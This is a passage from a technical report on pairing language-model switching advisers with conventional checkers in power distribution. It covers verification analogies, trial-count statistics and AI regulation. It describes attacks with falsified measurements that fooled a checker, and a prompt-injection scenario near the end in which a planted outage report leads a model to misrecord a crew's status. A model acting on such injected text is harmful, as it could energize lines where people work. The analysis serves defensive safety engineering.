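Existing rules can also be wrong. The solver stores distances in hundredths of a meter, so 5 meters is stored as 500. A rule that mistakenly used 5 would accept balises 5 centimeters apart. This risk is greater when a language model drafts the rules and later proposes the edits, because one misunderstanding of the specification could affect both. To guard against this, Clearsy has a different engineer review every rule. The results of that review are not yet public, but they would be more informative about the method than the solver tests are.

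### Router configurations and network verifiers

A router passes data between networks, and its configuration file determines which routes it accepts and announces to its neighbors. As with switching, a set of these files can be wrong even when each one looks right. A network verifier reads all the files and calculates the resulting routes without using the real routers.

Suppose a company buys internet access from providers A and B and does not want to carry traffic between them. The router facing A can label every route it learns from A, and the router facing B can withhold the labelled routes from B. If a language model writes the second router's configuration file correctly but leaves the label out of the first router's file, both files are valid but the filter blocks nothing. A verifier that examines both files would find a route from A that reaches B, and could include that route in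 its error message.

Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, gave GPT-4 a task of this kind and also asked it to translate a configuration from Cisco's format to Juniper's. GPT-4's unaided drafts had serious errors in syntax, connections between routers, and behavior. A program then turned the verifiers' findings into new prompts. Both tasks ended with configurations that passed, but people still had to write some of the prompts. For each prompt a person wrote, the program wrote about ten in the translation task and six in the other.

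These ratios measure how much human work the program saved, not how safe the results were. They also come from an old model. A current one would probably need fewer corrections, but someone would still have to state what the network should do. In the translation task, the original configuration served as the specification. In the example with two providers, a person has to write down that traffic must not pass between them, or the verifier will not flag a configuration that allows it.

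Checking tools can also fail outright. In October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and took its services down for about six hours. *More details about the October 4 outage* (Janardhan, 2021), the company's own account, says that an audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. No language model was involved. The outage also cut off the engineers' normal remote access, so some had to travel to the data centers to fix the problem.

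### What carries over to switching

The three fields differ in ways that affect which methods a utility can borrow.

| | Distribution switching | Train-control data | Router configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Clear for supply, loops, voltage and current; often incomplete for crews and local priorities | Detailed public specifications, only partly in a form that a solver can test | Clear for how routers behave; often incomplete for what the company wants |
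| Undoing a bad change | Seconds with a remote switch, but an outage or injury has already happened | Simple before the line opens, harder once trains use the data | Often minutes, unless the change cuts off access |
| Cost of a failure | Lost supply, damaged equipment, possible electrocution | Possible derailment or collision | Lost service, sometimes worldwide, usually without direct injury |

A utility can write a complete set of basic rules more easily than a railway can. A few equations and a graph search cover the electrical state of a feeder, while the railway engineers started with 147 separate rules. Conditions outside those equations, such as temporary grounds or a hospital's failing generator, are harder for a utility to cover. A coverage list like the railway's could include each of these conditions and the program or person responsible for checking it.

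The railway method does not solve the problem of wrong records, because the solver tests only whether the data obey the rules, not whether a balise is where the database puts it. If the database places two balises 6 meters apart but the crew installed them 4 meters apart, the data still pass the spacing rule. A utility has the same problem when a switch is closed in the field but open in its records.

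On Juniper routers, an engineer can apply a change that the router undoes unless the engineer confirms it within a set time, ten minutes by default. This helps when a bad change has cut off the engineer's own access. Copying this timer to power networks could be deadly. If a switch opened to isolate a damaged section of line and closed again after ten minutes because nobody had confirmed the change, it could energize the line while a crew was working on it.

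The time available for checking also differs. Railway engineers can check data before a line opens, so a solver run of ten or fifteen minutes causes little delay. A computer network engineer can usually postpone a planned change until the verifier has finished. Switching to reduce losses can also wait, so a utility could run the full set of tests and review the plan without rushing. After a storm, every minute of checking prolongs the outage, so the utility has to write and test its rules beforehand.

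## How many trials a reliability claim needs

Before a utility relies on a checker, it will want to know how often an unsafe plan gets through. Tests can estimate this rate only to a precision that depends on the number of trials. Estimating the rate of rare failures takes far more trials than the switching studies described so far included.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

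(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials.

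If 500 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%. With 10 failure-free trials, the bound is about 26%. The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials gives 30% in that case, because it is less accurate for so few trials. Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000 at the same confidence level takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

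A test of that length is hard to pass. A system that fails at exactly the claimed rate would average three failures in 300,000 trials and have only a 5% chance of none. To have a 90% chance of no failures, a system would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 2.8 million. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need about 470,000 trials.

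Some papers report a Wilson interval instead, which also works when there are failures. If r is the observed failure rate, the interval runs between the two values of

[r + z²/2n ± z · √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With no failures, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), or roughly 3.8/n. Rafy, whose checker released no unsafe actions in 500 trials, gives an interval of 0 to 0.76%, compared with 0.6% by the rule of three. Most of the difference arises because the Wilson interval is two-sided and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at one end.

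The Wilson interval is more informative when a checker has made mistakes. In Xia's study of solar export requests, the full method, which used meter readings and a partial step, approved 3.1% of 147 unsafe requests when an attacker had falsified the measurements. The interval is 1.3% to 7.3%, so the true rate could be more than twice the reported one.

### Bad proposals and bad releases

The rate of unsafe proposals describes the language model, and the unsafe approval rate describes the checker. Customers are affected by the rate of unsafe releases, which is the product of the two:

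unsafe releases = unsafe proposals × unsafe approval rate.

Only unsafe proposals can reveal a miss by the checker. Rafy's 500 trials included 421 unsafe proposals, so the upper bound on the unsafe approval rate is 0.7%, slightly higher than the bound for all 500 trials. If only 10% of the 500 proposals had been unsafe, the bound would have been about 6%, even with no misses.

Suppose a utility receives 10,000 switching proposals a year, 10% of them are unsafe, and the checker approves 3% of the unsafe ones. That makes 1,000 unsafe proposals and 30 unsafe releases a year. If the utility will accept only one unsafe release in ten years, the checker can approve at most one unsafe proposal for every 100,000 proposals received.

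With the same language model, the checker could then miss at most 1 in 10,000 unsafe proposals, and supporting that claim would take 30,000 tests without a miss. Alternatively, the checker could stay the same if the model made at most one unsafe proposal in 3,000.

Testing the checker separately is also much faster. At 28 milliseconds per power flow, 30,000 tests take 14 minutes. Testing the whole system would require 300,000 replies from the language model, which would take 69 days if they ran one after another at 20 seconds each. Money is less of an obstacle, since Xia's 1,500 trials with three Claude models cost $61 in total.

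Multiplying the model's average error rate by the checker's average miss rate can badly underestimate how often errors get through, because both may do worse on the same decisions. For example, this could happen if the records were wrong for the feeders involved in 5% of decisions.

| | Correct records | Wrong records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | 95% | 5% |
| Proposals that are unsafe | 8% | 50% |
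| Unsafe proposals that the checker approves | 1% | 40% |
| Unsafe releases per 10,000 decisions | 8 | 100 |

About 10% of the model's proposals are unsafe. If a tester spreads artificial unsafe proposals evenly over all decisions, the checker approves about 3% of them. Multiplying these rates gives 30 unsafe releases a year, but the true number is 108, because the model makes most of its unsafe proposals where the checker is least likely to catch them. The multiplication is correct only if the approval rate is measured on the model's own unsafe proposals, in the proportions in which they occur.

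Separate development does not guarantee independent failures. Xia cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently for the same task failed together more often than expected by chance.

### What a large number of trials can hide

A random sample of 500 decisions may contain very few dangerous ones. If 2% of decisions occur during storms, the sample has about 10 storm cases. If none of the 500 fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6% overall but 26% in storms. A tester can include more storm cases, but must then weight the results by how often storms occur to estimate a yearly rate.

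Existing studies cover a narrow range of conditions. Xia's cases are all at midday, with loads between 30% and 65% of the peak. Rafy varied the total load between 82% and 108% of its standard value. Neither study shows how a checker would perform on a winter evening when a feeder is already supplying a neighbouring feeder's customers.

Scenarios from the same feeder are also not fully independent. If 10,000 scenarios from 10 feeders produce no failure, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. But a wrong line rating can affect every scenario on its feeder. If 10 randomly chosen feeders show no failures, a quarter of the utility's feeders could still have such an error. All of Xia's 1,654 requests came from one feeder, and all the near-limit ones arose beyond the same voltage regulator.

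Trials that reuse the same cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Without a checker, the three language models in Xia caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests with falsified measurements, and Xia gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the violation rate. The 174 requests come from 29 situations, each tested with two versions of the attack on three models. Counting only the 29 situations would raise the bound to about 10%. The most reasonable figure is between these two, since the models did not all respond in the same way.

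Changes to the language model, its prompts or the network can make old trial results unreliable. A new version of the model, for example, may make different mistakes. At 10,000 decisions a year, 300,000 trials in ordinary operation would take 30 years, far longer than any current model is likely to stay in service. Evidence about the checker stays valid for longer, but the utility should still test the checker on unsafe proposals from each new model.

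A more basic problem is that the test oracle, the program or person that decides whether each answer was correct, may share the checker's network model, as it did in Rafy's main experiment. More trials then narrow the interval without revealing errors in that model. Rafy later found a 30% unsafe approval rate when line ratings were wrong, about 40 times the upper end of the original interval.

Confidence intervals also offer little protection against an attacker, who can look for the cases that fail. Xia's figure of 3.1% came from attacks designed to deceive the original checker. When Xia designed attacks against the improved method, that method approved 87% of the unsafe requests in a new set of cases. The false data made solar units seem already near full output, so the network model predicted only a small further voltage rise. Xia then based the prediction on the export limits the operator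 had set, which reduced the approval rate to 20%.

### Targets from functional safety

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems and similar equipment have long had numerical targets for failure. The main international standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic systems that carry out safety functions, which keep equipment in a safe state or return it to one. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a target for the probability that a function fails when needed, if the function has to act no more than once a year, or for the number of dangerous failures per hour, if it acts more often.

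The table adds the amount of failure-free testing that would support the upper limit of each level by the rule of three.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
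| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The checker in the worked example receives about 1,000 unsafe proposals a year, so the hourly targets apply. The upper limit for SIL 1, the standard's lowest level, is one dangerous failure in about 11 years, which is close to the utility's goal of one unsafe release in ten years.

A clean test alone would not qualify a checker for a SIL. The numerical targets work best for random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out. Software bugs are systematic: they cause the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how engineers specify, write and review software. It does not specify which level a particular industry needs, so a utility would have to work that out from its own hazards, taking into account other safeguards such as protective relays and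 locked switches.

Engineers usually make the reliability claim for the checker because they can specify exactly what it has to do. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, the main international guidance on AI in safety systems. It explains that a machine-learning model's behavior comes from its training data, not a specification. Extra training to reduce one risk can also affect the measures against another, so testers cannot check each measure separately.

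TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards cover Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk enough for Class III. A large language model that writes switching plans probably belongs in Class III.

The guidance also classifies AI by how a system uses it. One category covers AI that is outside the safety function but changes how often that function must act. A language model that sends unsafe plans to a checker falls into this category, and the guidance has no adequate methods for Class III technology used this way. It does allow such technology if the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

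A utility could nearly achieve this separation by assuming that every proposal is unsafe. In the worked example, the checker would then need an unsafe approval rate of 1 in 100,000, supported by 300,000 tests with no unsafe approvals. The claim would no longer depend on how often a particular model makes mistakes, but the tests would still have to include the kinds of mistakes it makes.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is being replaced. Voting on its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on November 13, 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to the draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the new edition applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC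 TS 22440, but not to Class III software.

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will set requirements, whereas TR 5469 only gives information. The scope on DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, includes using conventional safety functions to guard a system that contains AI, as a checker does for a language model. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

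### Collecting evidence in stages

A utility needs evidence from more than one kind of test. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI for running computer networks, argues that different types of test support claims of different strength. A high score on written answers to fixed prompts shows only that a model can produce plausible text. Tests in a controlled copy of the system, and then on an active test network, can support stronger claims.

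A utility can start by replaying past outages and planned switching. The model and the checker should receive the records as they stood at the time, including the mistakes. The oracle can use any corrections engineers have made since, so that it doesn't share the checker's errors. Replay also shows how often the checker refuses plans that operators carried out safely. Replay cannot show for certain what would have happened under a different plan, and a few years of records may include only a handful of severe storms.

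Testers can fill some of these gaps by injecting faults. They can swap lines in a valid proposal, change a recorded switch position or delay a measurement, then see whether the checker detects the fault. TR 5469 points out that simulation allows combinations of faults that would be impossible to create in real equipment.

For some checks, a program can test every case, so no statistics are needed. The 33-bus feeder has 37 lines, and 50,751 of the 435,897 ways to open five of them leave a valid tree. Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem gives the number of valid trees without a search, so a graph check that accepts any other number has a bug. Running a power flow on all the valid trees would take about 24 minutes for each set of loads. This would thoroughly test the checker's program on one feeder, but not whether that feeder's records are right.

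In July 2026 the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER (2026), announced Stormbreaker, a testbed developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for testing language models and AI agents in power systems. It extends the laboratory's Mjölnir testbed, which CESER launched in April to measure how well energy-sector AI models withstand attacks.

Stormbreaker supports two main methods. In configuration transfer, testers change one or more parts of the system, such as the prompt, the tools or the simulated environment, and measure the effect. A utility could use this to find out whether a new prompt makes unsafe switching plans more common. In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. They might add conflicting outage reports one at a time. This shows which conditions make a model fail but not how often it would fail in service, because the testers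 choose the cases for their difficulty. CESER's announcement contains no test results.

The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects real switch controllers and relays to a simulated network. It can reveal problems that are hard to reproduce in software, such as a delayed command or a switch that reports its new position too early. Running the same scenarios in software and on hardware also shows whether the simulation is realistic. These tests are too slow to establish a very low failure rate, since even 300 runs without a failure only support an upper bound of 1% on that rate. Rafy and Xia both leave hardware tests to future work.

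After that, the system can run alongside operators without controlling anything. In the worked example, a year of this would produce about 1,000 unsafe proposals. If the checker caught them all, the upper bound on its unsafe approval rate would be 0.3%. Engineers would have to judge each proposal by simulation, because nobody would carry it out. But the checker can also examine the operators' own plans, and engineers can test the network model directly by comparing the checker's predicted voltages with meter readings after the switching. Operators should not see the language model's proposal before they make their own plan, because it might influence them.

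A limited release could begin with transfers that engineers have already studied, on a few feeders and in good weather, with an operator approving each one. At ten a day, 3,000 transfers would take 300 days. If none were unsafe, they would support an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of unsafe transfers under those conditions, but storm restoration would need separate evidence.

The utility should decide before the trial which events will stop it, such as an unexpected loss of supply or an overload. TR 5469 recommends adding reported incidents to the test scenarios. Passing those scenarios after a repair shows the repair works on known cases, but the count of clean trials for the repaired system must restart from zero, with new cases.

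## What laws and operating rules require

The main laws and guidance on AI set no numerical reliability requirement for a utility's checker. The European Union has binding rules for some AI in electricity supply, but an AI system that advises on switching may fall outside them. In the United States and Great Britain, the relevant AI guidance is voluntary, and the binding rules apply to a utility's service and working practices, whatever software it uses.

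### The European Union's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what this covers.

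The Commission interprets the Act to mean that an AI system is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure against risks of physical harm to people or damage to property. The utility must also be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. A utility doesn't have to tell suppliers whether it has this status, but it can require compliance with the Act in its purchase contracts.

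The draft excludes tools that only optimize cost or efficiency. A tool that recommends ways to reduce losses is therefore probably not high-risk, even though a bad recommendation could overload a line.

Restoration is harder to classify. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. The Commission does not classify as high-risk a system that warns the control center of a coming outage, after which the operator may switch loads. It reasons that the operator takes the action, other safeguards exist, and a false warning causes no outage. The first two reasons could also apply to a system that recommends restoration plans, but the third does not, because an operator who follows a wrong plan can cause an outage or energize a line where a crew is working.

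A developer cannot avoid the category just by requiring human approval. The Commission writes that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect its classification. At most, human involvement can help show that the system does only narrow or preparatory work. This position is hard to reconcile with the outage-warning example, which relies partly on the operator's role.

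The checker matters too, because the draft takes into account whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A program that only follows human-written rules is not AI under the Act, so a checker built from a graph search and a power-flow calculation would count as a conventional backup. If the checker also used AI, the Commission would probably judge it and the language model as one system.

Under the draft, a language model is probably high-risk if it isolates faults by operating switches itself, but probably not if its plans must pass a conventional checker and an operator. However, the European Commission justifies the high-risk category on its *Critical Infrastructure* page by the danger to life and the disruption it expects if such systems fail. This suggests a broader test than whether a system has a protective function.

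The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are also not binding, and they acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

Under this reading, the language model would fall outside the high-risk category partly because of the checker, but the Act would then not require anyone to show that the checker works. A utility could present a checker as a backup even if it had wrong line ratings, like the one in Rafy's experiment.

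### Duties and dates under the AI Act

If a switching tool is high-risk, most of the duties fall on its provider, the organization that develops it and puts it on the market or into service. A utility that builds its own advisory tool on a general-purpose language model would be both provider and user.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires the user to keep those logs for at least six months. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions.

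Of these duties, only log-keeping comes with a number. A provider might set a threshold that lets its checker approve 1 in 100 unsafe proposals. For the utility in the earlier example, which has 1,000 unsafe proposals a year, that would mean ten unsafe releases annually. The authorities could object that this threshold is not appropriate, but the Act gives no figure to compare it with.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, which would include a switching adviser, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies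 the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties began. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission had missed its February deadline for the guidelines and that more than 110 EU businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

Systems already in use before December 2, 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2, 2030 to comply. A tool built on a language model may not stay exempt for long, because new models appear every few months and replacing the model could count as a significant change.

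### Federal and state rules in the United States

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk power system, meaning the large power plants and the high-voltage network. The Federal Power Act excludes local distribution facilities from that system. A 12.47-kilovolt feeder is therefore mostly outside NERC's standards, although a few standards, such as those on automatic load shedding when the grid's frequency falls, do apply to distribution companies.

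NERC has also published work on AI, but these publications create no duties. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, a NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations describes the rapid arrival of new products and the growing complexity of the bulk power system. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the US Energy Department, focuses on how AI could support that system's reliability. A distribution utility could borrow ideas from either document, but neither was written for distribution feeders.

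State commissions regulate local distribution by private utilities, while city-owned utilities and cooperatives often answer to their own boards. A state can inquire into utilities' use of AI, as New York has done, but commissions more commonly track the average minutes of interruption per customer per year, known as SAIDI.

SAIDI, the average outage time per customer per year, is too coarse to reveal a bad checker. If one wrong switching plan cuts off 2,000 of a utility's million customers for 30 minutes, SAIDI rises by 0.06 minutes. Thirty such mistakes in a year would add 1.8 minutes, while the average US customer loses power for about two hours a year even without major storms. Many commissions also exclude major storms from SAIDI, so it would not count outages caused by mistakes during those storms, when a restoration adviser is most useful.

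The most directly relevant federal rule is 29 CFR 1910.269, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's worker-safety standard for power-line work. Under this standard, nobody may start to re-energize a line until the crews have removed their protective grounds and released the line. The employer must ensure this whether a person or a program proposed the switching. A checker can enforce the rule only for crews and grounds that someone has recorded.

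### Advice from CISA and its partners

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

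It is debatable whether choosing switch positions is a safety decision. If a conventional checker and an operator must both approve each plan, the model's output is arguably only a suggestion. If the utility releases plans without either approval, the output determines whether a line is energized, which clearly affects safety.

The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. When a system only gives advice, operators can put its recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. A utility could do this by turning each proposal into a switching order, with the usual reviews and signatures.

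The guidance also favours sending data out of the control network without giving the AI standing access to that network. For switching, the control system could export a snapshot of switch positions and loads, and the model would return its plan as text for the checker to read, without having direct access to the switches.

The utility should test the system first on equipment built for testing, then in realistic setups outside live operation, including tests with real hardware, and only then in production. Operators should also know the system's false positive and false negative rates and set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

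Operators are left to choose the thresholds. The only figures are in a fictional example about generator maintenance, where the goals include 25% less downtime and at most 80% use of network bandwidth. The example has no figure for false alarms, which must only be "rare".

A utility could base such a threshold on the checker's rejections. In the earlier example, the checker rejects 124 of every 1,000 proposals, or about 12 in 100. The utility might switch to a conventional solver if the checker rejects more than 25 in a batch of 100, which would happen by chance in fewer than one batch in 1,000. This would detect a model that had become worse, but not a checker that had started to miss errors, because missed errors lower the number of rejections.

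### Ofgem's guidance in Great Britain

In May 2026, Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published the second edition of its AI guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, which sets out good practice for energy companies, AI developers and others. The guidance is not binding, but network companies' licences are. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking its licence conditions, and the company cannot excuse the breach by blaming its AI.

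Ofgem states that AI systems cannot be fully tested or completely explained. It expects much of a system's reliability to come from the people and equipment around the AI component, and suggests conventional safety functions and guardrails for AI that controls physical equipment. This supports using a separate checker. Ofgem's guidance mentions IEC 61508 as a source of established practice for conventional software, but does not set a safety integrity level or a maximum failure rate for AI.

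Companies should also compare AI with traditional alternatives before choosing it. A developer would find it easier to justify choosing AI for a storm restoration tool that has to use written reports than for a tool that advises on a small feeder, where a solver already does well.

Ofgem offers an "AI Reg Lab" where companies can explore regulatory questions about novel uses of AI. It has also proposed a technical sandbox for testing AI systems before live use. A sandbox would be most useful for a switching checker if the tests included records that contain errors.

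### What a developer could show today

| Text | Binding? | Whom it addresses | Measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2, 2027 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | No error rate; the provider sets its own |
| European Commission draft guidelines | No | Providers, users and authorities | None |
| NERC standards | Yes | Mainly companies in the bulk power system | None for AI switching advice |
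| US power-line work rule | Yes | Employers | No error rate, but crews must release a line before anyone re-energizes it |
| CISA guidance | No | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | None; the operator sets its own |
| Ofgem guidance | No | Anyone involved with AI in the British energy sector | None |
| British distribution licences | Yes | Licensed network companies | None for AI |

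A developer could already meet several of these demands. A program can easily log each prompt, reply and test result, and a conventional solver can serve as the fallback. The developer can also draw up a coverage list like the railway engineers', with a test for each known way of failing.

Accuracy is harder to document. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for current language models on this task, and Xia found that a checker's error rate depends heavily on the quality of the records. A developer that declared only the rate measured with correct records could badly mislead a utility with poor ones. The instructions should therefore state both the error rate and the quality of the records used to measure it.

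Evidence on human oversight is even weaker. A developer can prove that no plan goes ahead without approval, as Mylonas and colleagues did for their control-room assistant. But no published experiment shows how many bad switching plans operators would notice, so requiring their approval meets the wording of most of these texts more easily than it achieves their purpose.

### The dispute over AI-specific rules

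There is a strong case for relying on existing engineering rules for electrical limits, because a line overloads at the same current whether a person, a solver or a language model chose the configuration. The utility is responsible for the result in each case. Ofgem considers its present framework appropriate for AI, arguing that detailed rules would have to anticipate every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes quickly.

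The trade association Energy UK (2025) wanted even less prescription. In its response to Ofgem's draft of the first edition, it objected to an expectation that companies appoint an AI officer and asked for wording such as "could be" instead of "should be". In the current text, Ofgem only asks companies to consider the benefits of appointing one. The objection seems reasonable, because an AI officer would do little to stop a checker from using a wrong line rating.

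Respondents to Ofgem's *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* questioned whether the existing framework was suited to the challenges of AI. Ofgem revised the guidance and promised to keep the framework under review. CISA and its partners point out that current technical standards for AI are mostly designed for ordinary computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

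Language models also differ from conventional switching software in ways that existing rules may not cover. A utility normally decides when to update its software, but an outside company may change or withdraw a hosted model. If the model reads customers' outage reports, someone could put instructions for the model in a report (an attack known as prompt injection). The checker would still block a loop or an overload. But if the false report led the model to record that a crew had left a line when it had not, the checker might approve a plan that energized that line.

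These differences justify some narrow rules for AI. A regulator could require utilities to record the model's version, repeat the tests when the version changes, prevent outside text from altering safety records, and report unsafe plans that passed the checker. A separate voltage limit or loop test for AI would make less sense. A limit on how often the checker approves unsafe plans should also apply to plans from conventional solvers, because a checker with wrong records can approve their mistakes too.
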